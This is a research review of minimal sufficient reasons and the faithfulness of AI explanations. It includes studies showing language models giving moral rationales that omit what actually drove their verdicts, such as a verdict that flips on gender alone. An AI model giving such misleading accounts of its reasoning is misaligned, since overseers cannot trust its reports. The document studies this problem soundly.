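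Researchers have separate measures for these two readings. One measure deletes everything except the cited words to check whether the model stays confident in its verdict, while the other deletes only the cited words to check whether its confidence falls. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think that neither is the correct test of faithfulness and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

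They trace such disagreements to three choices: what the explanation claims, which comparison cases bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. Seven of the eight measures they analyse take an average, so an explanation can score well despite some exceptions. For a minimal sufficient reason, the definition settles two of these choices: the claim is that the cited facts are enough for the verdict, and it has to hold in every comparison case. Only the set of cases is left to choose. This makes the claim precise enough to prove, though some people will need a contrastive reason instead.

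### Behaviour and process

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. A minimal sufficient reason has only behavioural faithfulness.

Suppose a program replaces the weighted sum and checks four pairs of features in order: harm and deception, harm and a broken promise, harm and rudeness, deception and a broken promise. It returns "wrong" as soon as it finds a pair that is present. This program gives the same verdict as the weighted sum on all sixteen cases, so it has the same minimal sufficient reasons. When all four features are present, it stops after the first pair and never checks for a broken promise. Yet {deception, broken promise} is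 still a minimal sufficient reason for its verdict, because the program returns "wrong" for any act with those two features, whatever its other features. The reason correctly describes what the program would do across a range of cases without recording the steps it took in this one.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, regard this as a virtue and require reasons to depend only on the function a model computes, not on how it is written. Many tests of faithfulness rest on a stronger assumption, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* states without endorsing: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two programs for judging wrongdoing are a counterexample to this assumption, which would otherwise make minimal sufficient reasons a reliable guide to process as well.

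In a rule-based reasoner such as HERA, the gap between the explanation and the actual mechanism is small. HERA searches for reasons in the same formula that determines its verdicts, so there is no hidden mechanism that might work differently. The gap can be larger in neural networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an experiment on a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network could each do the whole job perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations. Even with full access to the network, the researchers could not single out one account of how it worked.

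The network's behaviour is much easier to explain. There are only four possible inputs, and changing either value in an input always flips the output, so the only minimal sufficient reason is both values together. But *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that networks with identical outputs can differ in their internal representations, and that this affects how sensitive they are to noise. Someone who wants to know how a disturbance inside a model will affect it therefore needs to know about its process too.

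Minimal sufficient reasons, like rationales, can come after the verdict. HERA searches for reasons once it has a verdict, and Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe formal explanations as post hoc. Darwiche and Hirth extract reasons from a logical circuit that makes the same decisions as the original classifier, rather than from the classifier itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, note that researchers also recover circuit-level accounts of neural networks from existing models.

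Unlike a rationale given after the verdict, a minimal sufficient reason comes with a proof. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes systems in which a separate component learns from human examples to write explanations of a model's decisions. These explanations may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Human ratings can't establish faithfulness either, because people can judge only how plausible an explanation sounds. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the rationales that language models give for their moral verdicts are faithful.

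The same paper argues that we will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. It recommends measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. Minimal sufficient reasons avoid this problem because they don't describe the model's reasoning.

### Anchor, LIME and SHAP

Many explanation methods offer more than free text but less than a proof. They run the model on variations of a case and estimate which features matter. Three of the best known appeared between 2016 and 2018:

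- LIME fits a simple weighted model to the verdicts on similar cases.
- SHAP divides the model's output among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out the gains from cooperation.
- Anchor looks for a set of facts that keeps the verdict the same in nearly all the variations it tries.

Anchor's developers described an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reads this literally as a claim of sufficiency, which a solver can test. Anchor looks for something closer to a probabilistic sufficient reason, which Bassan and colleagues define as a set of feature values that preserves the verdict with at least a stated probability. In the four-feature model, harm leads to the verdict "wrong" in seven of the eight combinations of the other features. If all eight are equally likely, harm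 alone is a probabilistic sufficient reason at a threshold of 85%, but not a sufficient reason.

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues checked LIME and Anchor explanations against exact reasons. For each of five public datasets, they trained a model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees, then tested the explanation of every distinct case. Each cell below gives the figure for LIME, followed by the figure for Anchor.

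| What the model predicts | Not sufficient | Sufficient but padded | Minimal and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% / 80.5% | 7.9% / 1.6% | 30.8% / 17.9% |
| Bad loans | 24.0% / 3.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 75.6% / 97.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1% / 99.4% | 4.6% / 0.4% | 1.3% / 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 71.9% / 84.4% | 20.6% / 1.7% | 7.5% / 13.9% |
| Credit risk (Germany) | 85.3% / 99.7% | 14.6% / 0.2% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

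Except for loans, most explanations from both methods had counterexamples. LIME requires the user to set how many features it reports, so the researchers used the size of a known minimal sufficient reason. LIME still usually chose a set that wasn't sufficient. But this test is harsh for methods designed to describe a model's behaviour near one case, because a single counterexample anywhere counts as a failure, however unlikely it is to occur. The figures therefore don't measure how often the explanations would mislead someone about realistic cases.

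SHAP's scores are harder to compare with reasons, because they answer a different question. Suppose a model condemns any act that harms or deceives, and we want to explain its verdict on an act that is harmful but honest. The only minimal sufficient reason is the harm. Now suppose that all four combinations of the two features are equally likely. Before we know anything about the act, the probability that the model condemns it is 3/4. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this probability when we learn about the feature, taken over both possible orders:

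| Order | Effect of harm | Effect of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first | from 3/4 to 1: +1/4 | no change: 0 |
| Honesty first | from 1/2 to 1: +1/2 | from 3/4 to 1/2: −1/4 |
| Average | +3/8 | −1/8 |

Honesty gets a score of −1/8 even though it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports errors of this kind and the reverse, where a feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient reason scores zero. It concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found similar problems in publicly available classifiers.

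That conclusion seems too strong for the example above. The negative score correctly reflects that the model condemns honest acts less often than deceptive ones. It misleads only if we take it to mean that honesty affected this verdict, which the harm was enough to determine.

### Which alternatives count

Someone has to choose the range of alternatives over which a reason must hold. If the range includes impossible cases, one of them may be the only counterexample to an otherwise good explanation. To test how much this matters, Yu and colleagues searched datasets for rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married", and ruled out any case that broke one. They then rechecked the three heuristic methods on 24 public datasets with three types of model. The table gives the lowest and highest average share of correct explanations across the model types.

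| Method | All combinations allowed | Rule-breaking cases excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |
| Anchor | 7–24% | 70–74% |

Many of the apparent errors therefore depended on cases such as unmarried husbands. SHAP's score may be high partly because the researchers counted every feature that favoured the verdict as part of its explanation, and a long list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods included unnecessary features.

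Gorji and Rubin offer a general way to deal with impossible cases, which is to treat the model as having no verdict on them. A reason then has to guarantee the verdict only in possible cases. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient took A and did not take B" shortens to "the patient took A". In logical terms, let κ be a formula that is true of exactly the possible cases, and φ a formula that is true when the model gives the verdict. The reasons are then the prime implicants of

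κ → φ

that are true of the case. Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason computed without the constraint contains a reason computed with it, or is identical to one. Adding a constraint can therefore never make the shortest reason longer.

Using κ ∧ φ instead of the first formula would treat impossible cases as if they had received the opposite verdict. A reason would then have to guarantee both that the case is possible and that it receives the verdict. In Gorji and Rubin's model of recovery from head injuries, one patient's prognosis had a reason with only three facts under the first formula, while under κ ∧ φ the only reason listed nearly every fact about the patient.

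The same thing can happen with moral verdicts. Suppose every insult harms the person insulted, so no possible act in the four-feature model is rude but harmless. Any rude act then scores at least 4, and {harm, rudeness} shortens to {rudeness}. The feature with the lowest weight is now the only one sufficient by itself. But this guarantee depends on every insult doing harm. If someone mutters an insult that nobody hears, the act may be rude but harmless, in which case the model will permit it.

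Constraints tend to make contrastive reasons longer. Before the new rule, removing the harm was enough to make the act permissible if the agent kept the promise. Under the rule, the act can't stay rude once the harm is gone, so the contrastive reason grows from {harm} to {harm, rudeness}. Yu and colleagues proved that every contrastive reason computed with constraints contains one computed without them. In their tree-based model of income, the smallest contrastive reasons grew from an average of 1.10 features to 2.13, while the smallest sufficient reasons shrank from 5.02 to 2.84. The longer contrastive reasons are more useful because they describe changes that could happen.

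A constraint can also make a fact that the model never uses a sufficient reason. Suppose a model condemns all harmful acts and no others, and every rude act is harmful. Then {rudeness} is a minimal sufficient reason for condemning a rude act, although the model ignores rudeness. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous and propose discarding a reason if another one covers all the same possible cases and more. Here {harm} covers every rude act and many other acts, so {rudeness} is discarded. In the four-feature model, {rudeness} would stay because no other sufficient reason covers every rude act.

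The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted as constraints held for more than 99% of new cases on average, but a rule without exceptions in one dataset can still fail elsewhere. Their method therefore identifies the rules each reason relies on, so that a person who doubts one of them can reject the reason. For neural networks, researchers often restrict the range to small changes around the case instead.

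The narrowest option is to check a reason only against a sample of cases. This is fast and works even if nobody can write the model as a formula, but Cooper and Amgoud show that the resulting reasons can contradict each other. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons may fit every animal in the sample, but a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs. If the reasons held for all possible animals, the model would have to classify the platypus as both a mammal and a non-mammal. Moral rationales can conflict in the same way. Someone might condemn one act "because it was a lie" and permit another "because it saved a life" without considering a lie that saves a life, for which the two reasons would require opposite verdicts.

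## Do the moral reasons that language models state match what drives their verdicts?

If a language model says an act is wrong because it broke a promise, we can test that explanation by changing the case. If the verdict depended on the promise, the model should give a different verdict on an act that keeps the promise but is otherwise the same. If the broken promise was enough for the verdict, the model should condemn every other act that breaks a promise. Researchers who ran similar tests in 2026 found that the reasons models state help predict their verdicts but often leave out facts that the verdicts depend on, so they don't guarantee what a model will do.

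### Predicting the next verdict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answer to a similar question. They recorded a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then prepared a second question that differed in a few details. A separate language model saw both questions and the first answer, and predicted the second answer once without the explanation and once with it.

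The improvement in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The normalized gain is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes predictions worse. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalized gain of 34.7%.

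The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets involve practical predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. The seventh consists of Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups of people or animals.

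Every model's explanations helped overall, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often the answer would change. When the real answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. A sufficient reason would help in the same way, by showing which changes to the input don't affect the answer.

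To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced the models' explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. A sensible reason for the same answer, written by a different model, therefore provided most of the benefit.

The average normalized gain was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. The gain was negative for all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so an observer would have done better to ignore that model's explanations. The low average doesn't prove that moral reasons are especially unfaithful, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in the features they contain. The researchers also built the moral pairs differently,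 by changing how many of each kind of character were in the two groups.

Across all seven datasets, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, at 15.1%, while GPT-5.2's was 7.7%. This count doesn't exclude cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

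Mayne and colleagues see their results as evidence in favor of stated reasons, which give an observer information that the answer alone does not. They acknowledge that this gain is an average and may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. A sufficient reason has to provide that guarantee, and one of their dilemmas shows that a stated reason can fall far short of it.

### A principle of inaction that depends on gender

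In this dilemma, a self-driving car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing its four passengers, or swerve and kill four pedestrians crossing on a red signal. The passengers are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. The pedestrians are two female doctors, a female executive and another woman.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that four people die either way, and that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car. The explanation also included two more general claims, that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving when the brakes have failed, and that the car should not deliberately hit pedestrians, even ones crossing illegally, if it can hit a barrier instead.

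The second question changed only the genders, making the passengers women and the pedestrians men. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Everything in its explanation still applied: four people would die either way, the pedestrians were outside the car, and the barrier was there. All five predictors had expected it to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two verdicts and justified the first by a "principle of not taking active measures". The paper's main text attributes this phrase to GPT-5.2, but in the transcripts it is Claude's.

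If we treat which group is male and which is female as a single feature, gender must belong to every minimal sufficient reason for the first verdict. Changing this feature alone flipped the verdict to "swerve", so all the other facts together are not enough to guarantee the first verdict. If we instead count the passengers' gender and the pedestrians' gender as two features, the same argument shows that every sufficient reason includes at least one of them.

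Even a rationale that listed every other fact about the case, including the professions, the red signal and the barrier, would not guarantee the verdict. However, the proof doesn't show that the principle of inaction played no part. The men die and the women live in both verdicts, which fits a simple rule of sparing women but also fits rules that combine gender with other facts. We would need verdicts on many more altered cases to tell these rules apart.

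The proof also assumes that the model gives each case a fixed verdict, but Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer from GPT-5.2 to each question. GPT-5.2 may choose at random when the numbers of deaths are equal, and in another such dilemma it described its own choice as arbitrary. If it does, no set of facts guarantees either verdict, even one that includes gender. Asking each question many times would settle this. Mayne and colleagues did so with two other models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and concluded that randomness did not explain most of the unfaithfulness they had measured. Whether or not GPT-5.2 chose at random, its stated principle does not guarantee the verdict.

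Mayne and colleagues checked which features had changed when models' explanations were highly misleading. In income predictions, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from misleading explanations that models usually hide social bias behind respectable principles.

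There were exceptions here too. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, yet every sufficient reason for the first prediction must include at least one of them. Because both changed at once, we can't tell which from these two answers.

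### Testing the cited factors one by one

When an explanation names specific factors, researchers can test each one separately. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (September 2026) did this with two business tasks, neither of which is a moral dilemma. In one, a model recommended one of 13 financial advisors to a client with 18 recorded features, such as age and financial goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. The model also had to choose the three factors that most influenced its answer from a fixed list and rank them.

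Pawar and colleagues then gave the factors two scores:

- For the necessity score, they changed one factor, asked the question three more times and counted how often the answer changed. They replaced a client's feature with a very different value, or deleted a risky passage from the prompt.
- For the sufficiency score, they kept one factor and hid the client's other 17 features, or deleted the other risky passages. They again asked three times, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

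The table gives averages over eight models, four of which are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. A correlation of 1 means the model's ranking of its three factors matched their scores perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.

| | Recommending an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ranking and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between ranking and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
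| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The advisor task looks worse partly because it has 15 uncited features, and only one of them has to score higher than the weakest of the three cited features. On average, the cited features scored slightly higher on necessity (0.584) than the three highest-scoring uncited features (0.561).

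In the prompt task, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules) appeared in the models' explanations more often than any other risk. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. Someone who used the explanations to decide what to monitor would have focused on the wrong risk.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. Without reasoning, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of its advisor recommendations and 25% of its prompt ratings. With the most reasoning, these figures fell to 40% and 3%. Its ranking of the factors improved less consistently.

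These scores can't show whether the cited factors are sufficient together. In the model of wrongdoing, the act that does harm, deceives, breaks a promise and is rude scores 8, and 4 is enough for "wrong". Removing any one feature leaves a score of at least 5, so each feature's necessity score is zero. No feature alone scores more than 3, so each sufficiency score is also zero, even though harm and deception together guarantee the verdict. A high sufficiency score wouldn't show that a feature guarantees the verdict either, because it comes from one altered case in which the other information is missing, not from every way that information could vary.

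### When the wording changes the verdict

A moral verdict may also depend on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. A fifth model rewrote the dilemmas while trying to preserve the underlying conflict, and the researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller sample.

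| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A short persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

Some of these changes are random. When the researchers ran the original dilemmas three times, the verdict varied in 8.3% of cases on average, so trivial edits had no clear effect. The last row is the least certain, because the models replied with free-form advice and another model had to infer a verdict from it. Two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed on only about two-thirds of them.

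One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. He ended by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7's explanation was that he was overstepping boundaries and being paternalistic. But he had treated her the same way in the first version, so his behaviour alone was not enough to produce the verdict. The explanations they quote contain criticism of his behaviour but not of the new remark.

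This is a problem for anyone who wants a sufficient reason made up only of moral facts. Suppose two versions of a story contain the same moral facts, but a model reliably gives them different verdicts. Then even the complete list of those facts can't guarantee either verdict, because all of them are true in both versions. We would have to count the manner of telling as a feature, and every sufficient reason would include it, just as every one included gender.

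It is debatable whether the moral facts stay the same. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out, a change in point of view can subtly affect how much control a person seems to have, or how clear their intentions are. The narrator's confident remark may also be evidence that he doesn't care how his girlfriend feels. If so, a model could reasonably take it into account, but a faithful rationale would then have to mention it.

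Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. When a model had first blamed nobody, 54.0% of its verdicts changed across the rewritten versions, compared with 8.9% when it had first blamed the other party. A rationale therefore predicts a model's verdict better when the case is fairly clear.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic result with eight newer models. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added irrelevant material (emotional stories, extra details or chat histories) and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning mostly did not. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, lists from the original and altered cases averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists from two unrelated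 cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69.

The comparison with unrelated cases is a weak test, because two lists could be very similar overall and still differ in the one feature that decides the verdict. Kilov and colleagues also didn't ask for verdicts, so their study shows that models can recognise much the same considerations despite distractions, but not that the models' verdicts depend on those considerations. The study is consistent with the Reddit results, where trivial edits also had little effect.

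### Agreeing with people for different reasons

Some researchers compare a model's reasons with those that people give, instead of altering cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) makes this comparison using 500 cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Three people judged each case, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases.

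The grounds they gave matched less well. For everyday wrongdoing, people and models could choose any number of ten principles, including avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number either chose. The average overlap was 0.350 between a person and a model, and only 0.420 between two people. Much of the difference therefore reflects how many reasonable grounds a moral verdict can have. The three leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.687.

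People and models differed most clearly in how they classified excuses. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

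This comparison doesn't test faithfulness, and Machidon and colleagues say that the stated grounds are not evidence of what caused a model's output. A model could cite the same principles as people while its verdicts depended on something else, or cite unusual principles that did determine its verdicts. To test the models' answer in the toll-booth case, we could change the car from stolen to borrowed. If a model still rejected the excuse, its verdict had not depended on the theft, although the theft might still have been sufficient for that verdict.

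Agreement in verdicts doesn't show that a model shares people's reasons either. Even if a model matched the majority on all 500 cases, its minimal sufficient reasons would also depend on its verdicts about altered versions of those cases, and it might disagree with people about those.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classified the style of models' moral reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles. AI judges graded more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas and placed 86% of them in the top two stages. Kasat and colleagues put the usual figure for people at about 20%. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

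Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, and suspect that training taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without developing the underlying reasoning. A uniform style is weak evidence for that, since a model can use lofty language to describe the fact that decided its verdict. They therefore also checked whether the stage of a model's reasons matched the stage of its choice. The two were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

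Such a mismatch is weaker evidence than GPT-5.2's reversal. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices, and a person at any stage could choose either side of his dilemmas, so it is unclear what makes a choice low-stage. In contrast, a verdict that reverses when only the genders change directly refutes the stated reason.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning might shape the verdict instead of justifying it afterwards. In the Reddit study, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, but moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed almost as many, so the study can't show whether the reasoning shaped the verdicts.

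In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model scored how much each step drew on five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only about one answer in six.

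Frequent changes of theory don't necessarily mean that the reasoning is fake. The scoring model had to divide 100 points among the five theories, and the top theory typically got only about 35, so a small shift could give another theory the highest score. In one of the four steps, the models were also asked to consider multiple perspectives. A verdict can also depend on considerations from several theories at once. For example, the minimal sufficient reason {harm, broken promise} combines a bad consequence with a breach of duty. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, step-by-step answers were less accurate when the models had to stick to one theory, at 53.4% compared with 60.8%.

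Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19 out of 1. This score measures whether the scoring model rated each change of theory as justified, not whether the reasoning determined the verdict. People who reviewed a sample of the changes judged 94.4% of them logically justified.

With the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations improved predictions more than the full reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have had trouble picking out what mattered from the reasoning. Future models may also show less reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

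## How much computation does a minimal sufficient reason take?

Tests on language models cover a few altered versions of a case, but a sufficient reason has to hold in every allowed version. Each extra yes-or-no feature can double the number of versions. Four features give 16, which a person can check by hand, but 30 give more than a billion. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where someone who could imagine the taste of one salad per second would need about 34 years to compare every combination.

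A program can often avoid going through the cases one by one. How much work remains depends on the kind of model and on which of four tasks we set it:

- checking whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason
- finding one minimal sufficient reason
- finding a smallest sufficient reason
- listing all the minimal sufficient reasons

### Finding one reason by deletion

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient reason is to start with all the facts about the case, which together are sufficient for the verdict, and try removing one fact at a time. If the remaining facts are still sufficient, the program leaves that fact out permanently. If not, it puts the fact back and tries the next one.

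In the model of wrongdoing, harm has a weight of 3, deception and a broken promise 2 each, and rudeness 1, and a score of 4 is enough for "wrong". Suppose all four features are present and the program tests harm first:

| Fact left out | Facts remaining | Score they guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | deception, promise, rudeness | 5 | drop harm |
| Deception | promise, rudeness | 3 | keep deception |
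| Broken promise | deception, rudeness | 3 | keep the promise |
| Rudeness | deception, promise | 4 | drop rudeness |

The result is {deception, promise}. In the reverse order, the program drops rudeness (leaving 7) and the promise (leaving 5), then keeps deception and harm because neither is enough alone, which gives {harm, deception}.

One pass through the facts is enough, because holding fewer facts fixed allows more altered cases and rules none out. If the program finds a counterexample to {promise, rudeness}, it is also a counterexample to every subset of that set, so the program still needs deception after dropping other facts. A case with n facts needs at most n checks.

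The program can produce any minimal reason by first testing every fact outside it. For example, testing deception and the promise first gives {harm, rudeness}. Whoever sets the order therefore has some control over the explanation. A company that wants to avoid mentioning deception could test it first and publish a correct minimal reason without it. But a fact that belongs to every sufficient reason will appear in the explanation whatever the order.

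Deletion also doesn't always find a smallest reason. If the threshold rises to 5 and the program tests harm first, it drops harm and then can't drop anything else. It returns {deception, promise, rudeness}, although {harm, deception} is a shorter reason. The difference in length can be much larger. For example, a model might condemn an act if it kills someone or if it has all of 20 minor faults. For a killing with all 20 faults, a program that tests the killing first drops it and returns the 20 faults, although the killing alone is sufficient.

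### Easy and hard questions

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.

NP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this model condemn any act?" is in NP, because a single condemned act proves that it does. co-NP is the class where a "no" has such a proof. Checking whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason is a co-NP question for any model that gives its verdicts quickly. One counterexample proves that the facts are not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that they are.

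The question of whether a case has a sufficient reason with at most five facts belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. A yes answer means that there is a set of at most five facts such that, for every altered case, the verdict stays the same. Naming the facts doesn't prove this, because checking that no altered case is a counterexample is itself a co-NP question. Questions in Σ₂ᵖ would be in NP if a program could get an instant answer to any NP question along the way.

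A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no polynomial-time program can solve an NP-hard problem. OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, but P versus NP remains open (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026), so NP-hardness is still a reason to expect that no polynomial-time program can solve a problem.

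Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard several questions are to answer for three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a verdict. A perceptron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the model of wrongdoing does. A multilayer network passes such sums through further layers. The row on finding one minimal reason follows from the deletion algorithm, and the other rows come from their paper.

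| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Find one minimal reason | polynomial | polynomial | up to one co-NP check per feature |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k facts flip the verdict? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
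| Count the altered cases that get a given verdict | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P in the last row is the counting version of NP, and researchers widely believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron because its features don't interact. A program ranks the facts by how strongly each supports the verdict and takes them from the top until they are sufficient. In the model of wrongdoing, harm gives 3 and deception brings the total to 5, so two facts are enough. If the two strongest facts had not been sufficient, no other pair would have been.

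To check whether a set of facts is sufficient for a decision tree's verdict, a program removes the branches that contradict those facts and checks whether the remaining branches all give the same verdict. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder. Each path to the opposite verdict contradicts at least one fact of the case, and a sufficient reason must include such a fact to block the path. A smallest reason is therefore a smallest set of facts that blocks every such path. A fact that blocks many paths may still be a bad choice if other facts that the program needs anyway block the same ones. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for decision trees, even though people often regard trees as the most transparent models.

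Multilayer networks are harder still because they can represent any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, for example, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both a and b are 1, so it works as an "and". Checking whether a network always gives the same verdict can therefore be as hard as checking whether an arbitrary formula is always true. The network produces each verdict in polynomial time, so explaining a verdict can be much harder than reaching it. However, Stenseke analysed problems based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that for most of them, reaching a verdict also takes too much computation, especially if the verdict has to be optimal.

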